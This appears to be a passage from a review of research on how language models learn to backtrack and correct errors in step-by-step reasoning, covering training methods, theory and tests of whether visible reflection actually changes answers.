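Language models get most of their ability from pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this text should contain mistakes and retractions. They used computer-generated grade-school word problems in which each quantity depends on others. For example, a problem might give the number of backpacks in a film studio in terms of the number in a dance studio. The calculations are trivial, so a model goes wrong mainly by trying to calculate a quantity before the ones it depends on.

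The researchers first trained a model on correct solutions only and looked for signs of its mistakes in its activations. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to predict whether the quantity the model had just named could be calculated yet. Training the probe also adjusted the model very slightly. Across all possible quantities, the probe was right 99% of the time. When the model had just made its first mistake in a solution, the probe detected it about 60% of the time.

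The activations often contained evidence of an error even as the model continued its solution. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has to process all the candidate quantities at once before it names one. After that, it can focus on what the named quantity depends on, which makes the missing value easier to detect.

Whenever the probe flagged a mistake, a program deleted the sentence and had the model write another, up to ten times per solution. This helped only a little, raising accuracy on one set of hard problems from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector helped much more, so even a detector that is right 99% of the time misses most of the possible gain.

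Pretraining on data with retractions worked far better. Ye and colleagues inserted false starts at the beginning of each sentence with probability p. Each false start named a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet, followed by a marker that withdrew it. They then repeated the draw, so several false starts could occur in a row. With p at 0.5, accuracy on the same hard problems rose from 78% to about 95%, even though the model trained with retractions saw fewer problems in the same number of training tokens.

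The trained model made very few false starts, even though its training data contained many. The data averaged p ÷ (1 − p) false starts per sentence. With p at 0.2, that is 0.25, or five in a solution of 20 sentences. The trained model made fewer than 0.3 per problem. The false starts in the data were spread over many wrong quantities, so a correct quantity usually remained the most likely choice. For the same reason, it made little difference whether training skipped the wrong quantities, as Yang and colleagues had done with their wrong steps.

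Teaching a model to backtrack after pretraining was harder. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on correct solutions and, to save money, used the common method of fine-tuning only a small number of added parameters on retractions. This didn't work as well as pretraining on retractions and sometimes lowered accuracy. Updating the whole model worked, but it took about as much computation as pretraining. Models seem to need almost no new training to detect errors but a lot to correct them. Tsui's Llama 3.1 8B needed much less fine-tuning, perhaps because its pretraining text already included some retractions.

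Realistic mistakes are hard to collect, so Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler way to imitate them. They copied a random later step of a correct solution to an earlier place and added a retraction right after it. This worked almost as well as carefully designed errors, and it doesn't require understanding the solution. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a review of work on backtracking, cautions that results of this kind came from models with only 124 million parameters.

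### Tree search rewritten as prose

Number games and generated problems have a fixed format, which makes searches easy to record. In *ASTRO*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) produced similar records for ordinary mathematics, using the kind of tree search that supplies training labels for critics.

1. Llama 3.3 70B searches for solutions to a problem, with eight candidate steps at each point and 16 rollouts for each candidate.
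2. A program picks one path that ends in the right answer and up to two that end in different wrong answers.
3. It puts the paths in order, so that the text follows a wrong path to its end, returns to the last point shared with the next path and continues from there.
4. The model rewrites the sequence as continuous prose.

In the inequality example, the text would use the miscopied bound to reach the answer 1, express doubt, return to step 1 and use the correct bound to reach the answer 2. Each time the text returns to an earlier step, the program inserts a fixed question about whether the solution is right so far. It also inserts this question at some points where the solution is correct, followed by a statement that all seems well. The question therefore doesn't indicate whether there is an error, and the model has to determine that after generating the question.

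The shared point where the text resumes isn't always just before the first error, which is also true of the critic training of Liu and colleagues. The examples also follow each wrong path to an answer, so they teach a model to recover from a failed attempt more than to stop at the step that went wrong.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 36,100 of these solutions and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. As a control, they trained the same model in the same two stages, but with direct solutions from the same search trees. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

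| Training of Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
| Direct solutions, then reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 60.5 | 27.1 |
| Solutions with backtracking, then reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

On MATH, 14 of the 16 points gained came without any examples of backtracking. The other two points amount to ten problems out of 500. The 2.9-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one of its 30 problems on average, though Kim and colleagues averaged over 16 runs.

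Versions of the model that backtracked more also scored higher, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. However, these versions came from successive points in the same training run. Both backtracking and accuracy rose during training, so the correlation would appear even if backtracking had no effect. The control is better evidence, and it suggests a small benefit.

### The latest prefix that can still succeed

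None of these methods defines exactly where a model should return to. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do so in a theory of learning to reason. They assume a validator, a program or model that can reliably judge a complete solution. A prefix counts as correct if some continuation of limited length would pass the validator. When a chain has failed, the right place to return to is the end of the latest correct prefix:

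return point = largest k for which steps 1 to k can still lead to a valid solution

For the inequality, k is 1, because the validator would reject any solution that relies on the miscopied bound. The return point can also come before the first error if a true step leads to a dead end, because the solver has to abandon that step too.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call their method the Diligent Learner and prove that it learns efficiently under two conditions. First, the model must have at least a fixed probability, γ, of writing a suitable next step from any correct prefix. Second, it must be able to learn to find the return point once a failed chain has grown long enough. They argue that finding this point in hindsight is much easier than choosing the right step in advance.

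Suppose γ is 0.5 and a solution takes 20 steps. A model that never backtracks succeeds about once in a million attempts. A model that always returns to the right point takes one wrong turn per step on average, or about 20 in total. If it abandons each one within 30 steps, it wastes at most about 600 steps.

Under the theory, the Diligent Learner can still succeed if it often backtracks to a point after the error, because it fails again and gets another chance to go further back. If it often backtracks further than necessary, it throws away sound steps and may never reach the end. By contrast, an early cut is safer for a program that cuts a solution once and retries, because that program cannot backtrack again.

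They also prove that imitating correct solutions can fail where this method succeeds. In their example, the input is a row of +1s and −1s. The first step multiplies half of them together, but the model isn't told which half, and working that out would take exponential time, so it can only guess whether the product is +1 or −1. Each later step multiplies the previous result by one more number from the row, which is easy to learn.

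During training, the examples always supply the right sign, so the model learns the later steps almost perfectly. When it is used, it builds on its own guess of the sign, and about half its answers are wrong. A similar mismatch between training and use hampered Pair-SFT. A model that could check the result and go back would only need to try the other sign.

It is still unknown whether real models meet the condition on γ. In *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) measured γ on logic-circuit reconstruction puzzles that get harder with every step. In small models, γ fell faster and faster as the depth increased. Frontier models partly avoided this decline. The guarantee depends on γ staying above some fixed level, so it may not hold for small models on long problems.

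### Learning from failed branches

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, turned the theory into a three-stage training system called Pyligent. The model writes one action at a time. It can add a step, give a final answer, or go back to a numbered earlier step and state a reason.

1. The model learns the format from correct solutions.
2. It continues from various points in those solutions, and an exact checker accepts or rejects each action.
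3. It trains on the results. If a failed branch left the correct path after step i, the target is an instruction to go back to step i.

The second and third stages repeat. They start near the end of each solution, where little remains to be done, and move towards the beginning.

When the model backtracks, a program deletes the failed branch and its false text from the context. Without a record of the mistake, the model may repeat it, so the program leaves a short note on what the model tried and why that failed. On small Sudoku puzzles, these notes raised the share of puzzles solved.

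The main test uses networks of points joined by one-way links. The model has to travel from a start to a goal and avoid a forbidden point, but it is shown only the links that leave its current position, not whether they lead to a dead end. The researchers trained Qwen3 0.6B on 300 examples and tested it on 200 networks.

| Training | Solved | Average actions | Average backtracks | Perfect backtracks |
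|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 3.8% | 24.2 | 0.5 | 23.2% |
| Pyligent | 76.5% | 11.0 | 2.1 | 47.7% |

Just under half of Pyligent's backtracks were perfect, meaning that they returned to exactly the point the theory prescribes, the last good step before the wrong turn. Most of the others still went back to an earlier point, and a later backtrack could correct an imprecise one.

The gap between 3.8% and 76.5% is so large partly because the task requires backtracking. A model that can't see where a link leads will often take a wrong one, and correct solutions contain no examples of what to do after that. The gain was smaller on problems where the model can see everything from the start. The next table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen3 4B solved. The Sudoku grids are four by four, and Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about restacking blocks.

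| Task | Correct solutions only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65 | 82 |
| Sudoku, hardest level | 48 | 66 |
| Sudoku with written reasons, mixed difficulty | 31 | 58 |
| Sudoku with written reasons, hardest level | 20 | 34 |
| Blocksworld | 29.4 | 50.4 |

Backtracking explains only part of these gains. It helped with just over 11% of the nearly 700 Blocksworld tasks that only Pyligent solved. In most of the others, the model presumably made better moves from the start, because exploration had given it more examples. Practising on its own mistakes also helped. A fresh copy of the model, trained once on all the data the process had collected, solved 69% of the mixed Sudoku puzzles rather than 82%.

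When Beresnev and colleagues trained the model on the failed Sudoku branches three times instead of once, it chose more accurately where to backtrack to, but Pyligent usually solved fewer puzzles. The extra practice at backtracking may have made the model worse at writing good continuations.

All of these tasks are small and have exact checkers. In the Sudoku puzzles with written reasons, the checker examined only the grids, so a false reason could pass. For most reasoning in ordinary language, no program can determine which partial solutions can still lead to a correct answer. Rollouts could estimate this, but with the same weaknesses as the rollout labels for critics.

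### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels for the steps the model should return to. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI started with a base model, which had only been pretrained, and showed it no example solutions. They rewarded it only for its format and final answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to over 70%, the chains of thought grew much longer, and the model began to stop and re-examine earlier steps.

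The reward has no term for backtracking, but training can still favour it. Suppose a model retracts a step in 5% of its chains, and these chains reach the right answer 40% of the time, compared with 25% for the rest. Under the advantage formula given earlier, chains with a retraction get about +0.33 on average and chains without one get about −0.02, so training makes retractions more common.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen backtracking only if the model already retracts steps now and then. If 5% of its reasoning chains contain a retraction, a group of 16 chains will include at least one such chain 56% of the time. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls below 2%, and training has almost nothing to strengthen.

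Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues found such a difference between base models in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen improved far more. Before this training, it showed four habits that Llama mostly lacked: checking its results, backtracking, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target.

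When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, it caught up with Qwen after the same training. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so Llama had evidently lacked the habits rather than the solutions. The experiment covers one game and two small models, but it suggests why the same training greatly improves one model and barely helps another.

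Kim and colleagues' work also complicates claims that reinforcement learning creates backtracking from nothing. They point out that most open attempts to reproduce reasoning models copy the outputs of an existing one or start from base models that already reflect on their work. Some of these base models improve even when the rewards are wrong or random, which suggests that training brings out behaviour they already had. Kim and colleagues chose Llama because it doesn't show this behaviour.

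### A signal that base models already carry

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origins of backtracking in a model's activations. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1. They ran both models on the same chains of thought and recorded their activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence. For each model, they took the difference between these activations and the overall average as a direction.

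They then steered the models by adding a direction to their activations, much as Tsui did with the role of a text.

| Source of the direction | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The base model thus already computes something that tends to precede a backtrack, but only the reasoning model backtracks in response. The base model's direction doesn't directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it must work through later processing. Random noise also increased backtracking, but much less.

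Ward and colleagues don't know what the direction represents, though it could be doubt or a sense that a line of thought has ended. It can only be one part of the mechanism, because it is active in much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is absent or carries on when it is present. They measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", although they checked this count against human and model judgements.

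The result comes from one model, which was trained to imitate a reasoning model and did not undergo reinforcement learning itself. Still, it fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model trained only on correct solutions can detect a mistake without acting on it. In both cases, training seems to connect backtracking to information the model already had.

### When backtracking hurts

*Stream of Search* compared searching with direct solutions but did not give them equal amounts of computation. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two at the same compute budget. One model wrote a long search with backtracking, while the other wrote several short, direct solutions in parallel. The direct model did better on Countdown, and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku.

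Search depth helps explain the difference. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three operations, so starting again repeats very little work. If a model gets each operation right 70% of the time, a single attempt succeeds 34% of the time, and at least one of eight attempts succeeds 96% of the time. At the same rate, a 40-step puzzle would take more than a million fresh attempts on average, so returning to the last good step saves far more work than it does in the four-number puzzle.

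Qin and colleagues also identify two ways that training on recorded searches can harm a model. The model may copy the search strategy of the program that produced the records, even where a better one exists. It also learns to write out many steps it could have worked out internally, because the records include every move. A direct model has to pick out promising operations before it writes anything, which may be the more useful skill on a short puzzle.

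Reinforcement learning removed some of these disadvantages. Models that could backtrack discovered new, much more efficient strategies, while models without backtracking gained less. Recorded searches may therefore be poor examples to copy exactly but a good starting point for reinforcement learning, which is also how Kim and colleagues used their rewritten trees.

In *How Much Backtracking Is Enough?* (2025), Cai, Wang and colleagues varied the number of backtracks in the examples a model imitated before reinforcement learning, and found that problems with more possibilities to search needed examples with more backtracks. Long examples with wrong content prepared a model about as well as correct ones, much as Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues had found on Countdown.

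Other studies do not agree on a figure. In the pretraining experiments of Ye and colleagues, accuracy kept rising until about half the sentences began with a mistake. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of backtracking examples from half the number of correct solutions to four times as many, accuracy fell by one or two points in most settings. In Pyligent, two extra passes over the failed branches usually lowered the share of Sudoku puzzles solved.

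## Checking whether visible backtracking corrects anything

When a model writes "wait, let me check", it may then correct a mistake, confirm an answer it already has, or repeat a mistake. Suppose a chain for the inequality miscopies the bound as 16 and reaches the answer 1. After "wait", the model could correct the bound to 20 and change its answer to 2, or it could redo the steps with 16 and get 1 again. Researchers distinguish these cases with four kinds of test, listed here from weakest to strongest.

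| Test | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Count phrases such as "wait" | How often the model writes as if it is reconsidering | No information about whether the answer improves |
| Compare successive answers in a chain | Whether the answer changed, and in which direction | Misses errors corrected before the first answer |
| Cut the chain before a reflection | What the model would have answered without it | Other extra text might have helped as much |
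| Change the text or the activations | Whether a passage influences the answer | The altered chain may be unlike anything the model writes |

### Counting phrases

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate". In a manual check of 100 matches, 94% were genuine attempts to correct or recalculate something. But a genuine attempt can fail. When Phi-4 continued flawed solutions, it used such words in 21% of cases after a statement of high confidence and in 23% after a warning that the last step was wrong. It reached the right answer in 2% of those cases after the statement of confidence and in 43% after the warning.

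### Following the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find every line that gave a candidate answer in a reasoning chain. They treated everything after the first candidate as reflection and checked whether each new candidate was right. They did this for eight reasoning models, with 3,427 chains per model from five mathematics tests.

More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used about 17 to 48% of the tokens and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

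Those gains are small partly because most first answers were already right. Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% at the first candidate to 84.7% at the end, so reflection removed a net of nearly a fifth of its errors. On OlympiadBench, its accuracy rose from 72.7% to 80.3%. The models also reflected on easy problems. Qwen3 8B gave an average of 6.9 candidate answers per chain on MATH but only 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025.

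This method misses any correction made before the first candidate answer. A model that restores the 20 immediately after step 2 never writes the answer 1, so Kang and colleagues would count its correction as ordinary reasoning. Their results therefore apply more to rechecking an answer than to the step-by-step backtracking that many training methods teach.

*The First Impression Problem* (2025) describes splitting a reasoning chain at words such as "wait" and "but", then finding the earliest piece that contains the final answer. This measures how much a model writes after reaching that answer, but it can't detect a different answer that the model gave earlier and abandoned.

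### More reflections in the training data

Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from reflections. They made six training sets by cutting correct chains after the first candidate answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflections covered about half as many problems as the one with the fewest.

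Models trained on Qwen3 8B chains with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and better reflection for only 0.3. With chains from DeepSeek-R1, reflection accounted for 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain. Kang and colleagues suggest that extra reflections expose a model to more ways of solving each problem.

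Two models showed a similar pattern after reinforcement learning. Their first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

Training on examples of successful correction didn't help either. The researchers varied, from none to all, the share of training problems whose chain turned a wrong answer into a right one. The chance that Llama followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one stayed between 5.0 and 5.9%, with no upward trend. For Qwen, that chance was lowest, at 3.6%, when every problem had such a chain.

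### Cutting the chain

Researchers can measure what reflection adds by stopping a model before it reflects and making it answer. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer and stopped Qwen3 8B there. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the chains became 30% shorter. This 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5-point gain from reflection that they found by comparing answers within complete chains.

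An average can hide large differences between problems. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers a problem, then repeatedly continues after the word "Wait" and answers again. The researchers sampled 20 answers after each round. On some problems, the share of correct answers rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while on others it fell or didn't change. The model could do new reasoning after "Wait", so even a large rise doesn't show that it found the mistake in its earlier answer.

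### Changing a step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested whether individual steps influence the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured the change in the probability of its original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

score = ½ × (size of the effect with earlier steps intact + size of the effect with earlier steps changed)

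Suppose the inequality chain ends with a check that x = 2 works. When the earlier steps are sound, changing the check lowers the probability of the answer 2 from 0.95 to 0.94. When the earlier steps are altered, it lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.20. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.40)/2, or about 0.2. The answer hardly depends on this check if the earlier work is sound, but the check could correct the answer if that work is wrong.

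On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6 35B scored 0.005 or less. Some of these steps were checks. Sometimes the model wrote a correct check after altered steps but still gave the answer those steps implied. Zhao and colleagues steered the activations at these checks and got the model to give the right answer in up to about 51% of such cases.

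A step can score low and still be useful. The model has to answer right after the step, so the test can miss a step that changes the later reasoning but not the immediate answer. "Let me try x = 2" might be such a step.

### Doubting a correct solution

If expressions of doubt helped models find errors, they should be less common after a correct solution. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested this on AIME 2024 with three reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each chain of thought at "Wait" and "Alternatively", inserted the full correct solution after each piece as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

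The models often kept reasoning for thousands of tokens, questioning the solution and sometimes ending with a wrong answer. One model accepted the correct answer almost 3,000 tokens later, citing the time it had left. The researchers observed only two cases in which a model consistently accepted the solution from some point in its chain onward and stopped soon after that point.

These results are preliminary, and Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues give no overall rejection rate. It can also be reasonable to check a solution that appears abruptly and may skip steps. But when a model reasons from a correct solution to a wrong answer, the doubts it writes are clearly not correcting errors.

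### Injecting doubt

Theron tested whether models notice their own errors and how they respond to doubt. Four open models that had not been trained in long reasoning solved problems from GSM8K and MATH. After every step, they gave their confidence, as a percentage, in that step and in all the steps so far. Theron kept the problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each flawed solution.

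A program then cut the solution off just after that error, set both percentages to 95% or 10%, and had the model continue. In half of the runs, the instructions also told the model to re-examine its steps if its confidence in all the steps so far was below 50%. The study covered 27,568 continuations, including those from further conditions and tests on sound solutions. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B after an error.

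| Stated confidence | Qwen, backtracking phrases | Qwen, right answers | Llama, backtracking phrases | Llama, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.8 | 21.2 | 17.3 | 10.6 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 27.5 | 33.9 | 20.8 |
| 95%, with the instruction | 6.7 | 23.0 | 49.1 | 16.6 |
| 10%, with the instruction | 46.7 | 38.0 | 92.3 | 32.5 |

The largest increases in backtracking phrases, from 3.8% to 46.7% in Qwen and from 17.3% to 92.3% in Llama, reflect both the low percentage and the instruction. The share of correct answers rose much less, by about 17 points in Qwen and 22 in Llama.

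Low stated confidence also caused backtracking where there was nothing to correct. When the preceding steps were sound and the instruction was in place, a stated confidence of 10% led to backtracking phrases in 42.0% of Qwen's continuations and 91.7% of Llama's, almost as often as after an error. When the stated confidence was 10% rather than 95%, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 84.0% for Qwen and from 76.2% to 53.4% for Llama.

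A critic could supply the low percentage whenever it flags a step, but it would have to be right often enough for the repairs to outweigh the damage:

minimum share of correct flags = loss on sound steps ÷ (gain on flawed steps + loss on sound steps)

With the instruction, this share is 28% for Qwen, 59% for Llama and 81% for Mistral 7B. These figures are based on the assumption that every correct flag marks the exact first error.

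The models' reported confidence rarely dropped when they made an error. At the first error, their average confidence in the steps so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. It fell by ten points or more in 8.7% of Llama's errors and in at most 1.6% of the other models' errors. The models do respond when doubt comes from outside, so Theron concludes that self-correction fails mainly because they don't detect errors as they write.

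The stated percentages are strong evidence of poor self-monitoring, but a model's activations may still contain information about an error. Poor repair was also a serious limit, since most continuations failed even with doubt placed exactly at the error. About 61% of Qwen's original solutions and 55% of Llama's were right on the same problems, so starting again might have worked better than continuing with doubt. This comparison is rough because harder problems may have produced more of the flawed solutions. Theron didn't test any reasoning models.

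*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that even the sentence "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" alone helped two Qwen3 base models recover from failed chains, though it helped less when it came later in the chain. The experiment used only failed chains, so it doesn't show how often the same sentence would derail a correct one.

### Accuracy and cause

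If chains that backtrack are more accurate, the backtracking may not be the reason. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones right, whether or not it backtracks. It backtracks on 40% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones. With 1,000 problems of each kind, 78% of the chains that backtrack are correct (390 of 500), compared with 54% of the others (810 of 1,500), because a larger share of the backtracking chains are on easy problems.

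| | Easy | Hard | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With backtracking | 400 | 100 | 390 of 500 | 78% |
| Without backtracking | 600 | 900 | 810 of 1,500 | 54% |

Backtracking appears to add 24 points, although it has no effect. If the model backtracked mostly on hard problems, the same comparison would make backtracking look harmful.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, found a gap of this second kind. They had GPT-4o identify changes of strategy in more than a million chains, most of them from small models during reinforcement learning. On MATH, Qwen2.5 1.5B was right in 14.4% of chains with such a change and 32.7% of those without one. When they controlled for the problem and the temperature, the gap shrank from about 18 points to 8. Even the remaining 8 points may not be an effect of changing strategy, because a model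 may change course when an attempt is already going badly.

They also made the same model reconsider every answer, which raised accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%, even though spontaneous changes were associated with lower accuracy. Based on the published counts, the model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose because the model started with many more wrong answers than right ones. If it kept reconsidering at those rates, accuracy would level off at about 50%.

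### Reversals without words

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons without writing out steps. Huginn passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. Cui and Ye could read out the answer it would give after each of 30 passes.

The model answered 260 questions with four options each. On a question about how starfish are classified, its leading option was first "fish" and later the correct answer, "echinoderm". A case counted as a reversal when one option led for at least three passes and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest.

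That comparison has the weakness described above, since the model may reverse more often on questions it can answer. The direction of the changes is better evidence. In 72% of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, and in 52% it switched to the right answer. Each readout is the answer the model would have given if stopped there, so the readouts also work as a cut test. In about half of the reversals, stopping the model before it reversed would have left a wrong answer that it later corrected.

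The researchers also replaced the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones. The model's probabilities took 54% more passes to settle on the original questions than on the altered ones, so the difficulty of the options affected how long it searched. The experiment covered only one small model and short questions, and the model's internal reversals don't show whether a written "wait" serves the same function.

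Models that write out their reasoning can also correct an error silently. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors in chains of thought for GSM8K problems. In 55 to 78% of cases, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs left the error in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. They corrected it openly in less than 6% of cases, while Qwen3 4B did so in 42.7%.

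Silent recovery was much rarer for errors that the models made themselves, occurring in at most 1.9% of all GSM8K cases, or about one in nine of the chains that had reached a wrong conclusion. Counting backtracking phrases can therefore miss real corrections as well as include phrases that correct nothing, but Phan and colleagues' results with planted errors probably overstate how often real corrections are missed.

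### Backtracking after a failed proof

A model's backtracking is more informative when a reliable check triggers it. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model translate each step into formal logic, and a solver then tests whether the premises can be true while the conclusion is false. In the inequality example, step 2 would fail because x = 2 satisfies x² + 4x + 4 < 20 but not (x + 2)² < 16. Step 3 would pass because it follows from step 2.

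The system also checks that the step uses only the given premises and acceptable background knowledge. If a step scores too low, a program discards it, gives the model a short description of the failure, and has it try again from the last accepted step. The solver detects and locates the error, so the model only has to write a better step.

Across eight tests, this raised GPT-4o mini's average accuracy from 70.7% to 78.5%. On ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 79.9%. But on LogiQA, a reading and logic test, it fell from 61.9% to 54.6%, even though the share of steps that failed verification dropped from 46% to 16%. Steps that pass a solver can still lead to a wrong answer if the translation is faulty or the steps don't address the question.

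The solver may not account for all of the gain. On SARA, a set of tax-law questions, Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.0 points when the system checked only the premises, 9.6 when it used only the solver, and 10.7 when it used both. The main baseline was an ordinary reasoning chain, so some of the gain could come simply from rewriting a step, as it did with the random restarts of Tyen and colleagues.

Hu and colleagues also trained models to imitate the recorded backtracking. Llama's average accuracy rose to 68.1%, compared with 56.8% when the solver guided the untrained model. They also calculated a score in which a right answer with three of its four steps verified counts as 0.75. The trained model scored 39.2% and the solver-guided one 47.2%. The trained model gave more right answers, but its steps were less reliable without the solver.

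### A checking procedure

Combining these tests gives a procedure for any model and set of problems with known answers.

1. Sample several chains per problem, and compare chains only with others for the same problem.
2. Cut each chain just before and just after a reflection, and sample 20 answers from each point.
3. Spend the same number of tokens on fresh attempts, and compare the final accuracy.
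4. Repeat the test after planted errors and after sound steps, and record how often the model backtracks in each case.
5. Change what the reflection concludes, and see whether the answer changes with it.

With 20 answers per cut, a rise from 10 right answers to 13 could easily be chance, so small effects need many chains.

| Outcome | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Answers are the same before and after the reflection | It confirms the answer or does nothing, and cutting it would save tokens |
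| Repairs outnumber breakages, and the result beats fresh attempts | The reflection improves answers on these problems |
| Accuracy rises, but no more than with fresh attempts | Extra computation may explain the gain |
| The model backtracks as often after sound steps as after errors | The backtracking is a habit or a response to a cue, not a sign of noticing errors |
| The answer follows the altered reflection | The model uses what the reflection says |
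| The answer is right, but the error remains in the chain | The correction happened outside the visible reasoning |
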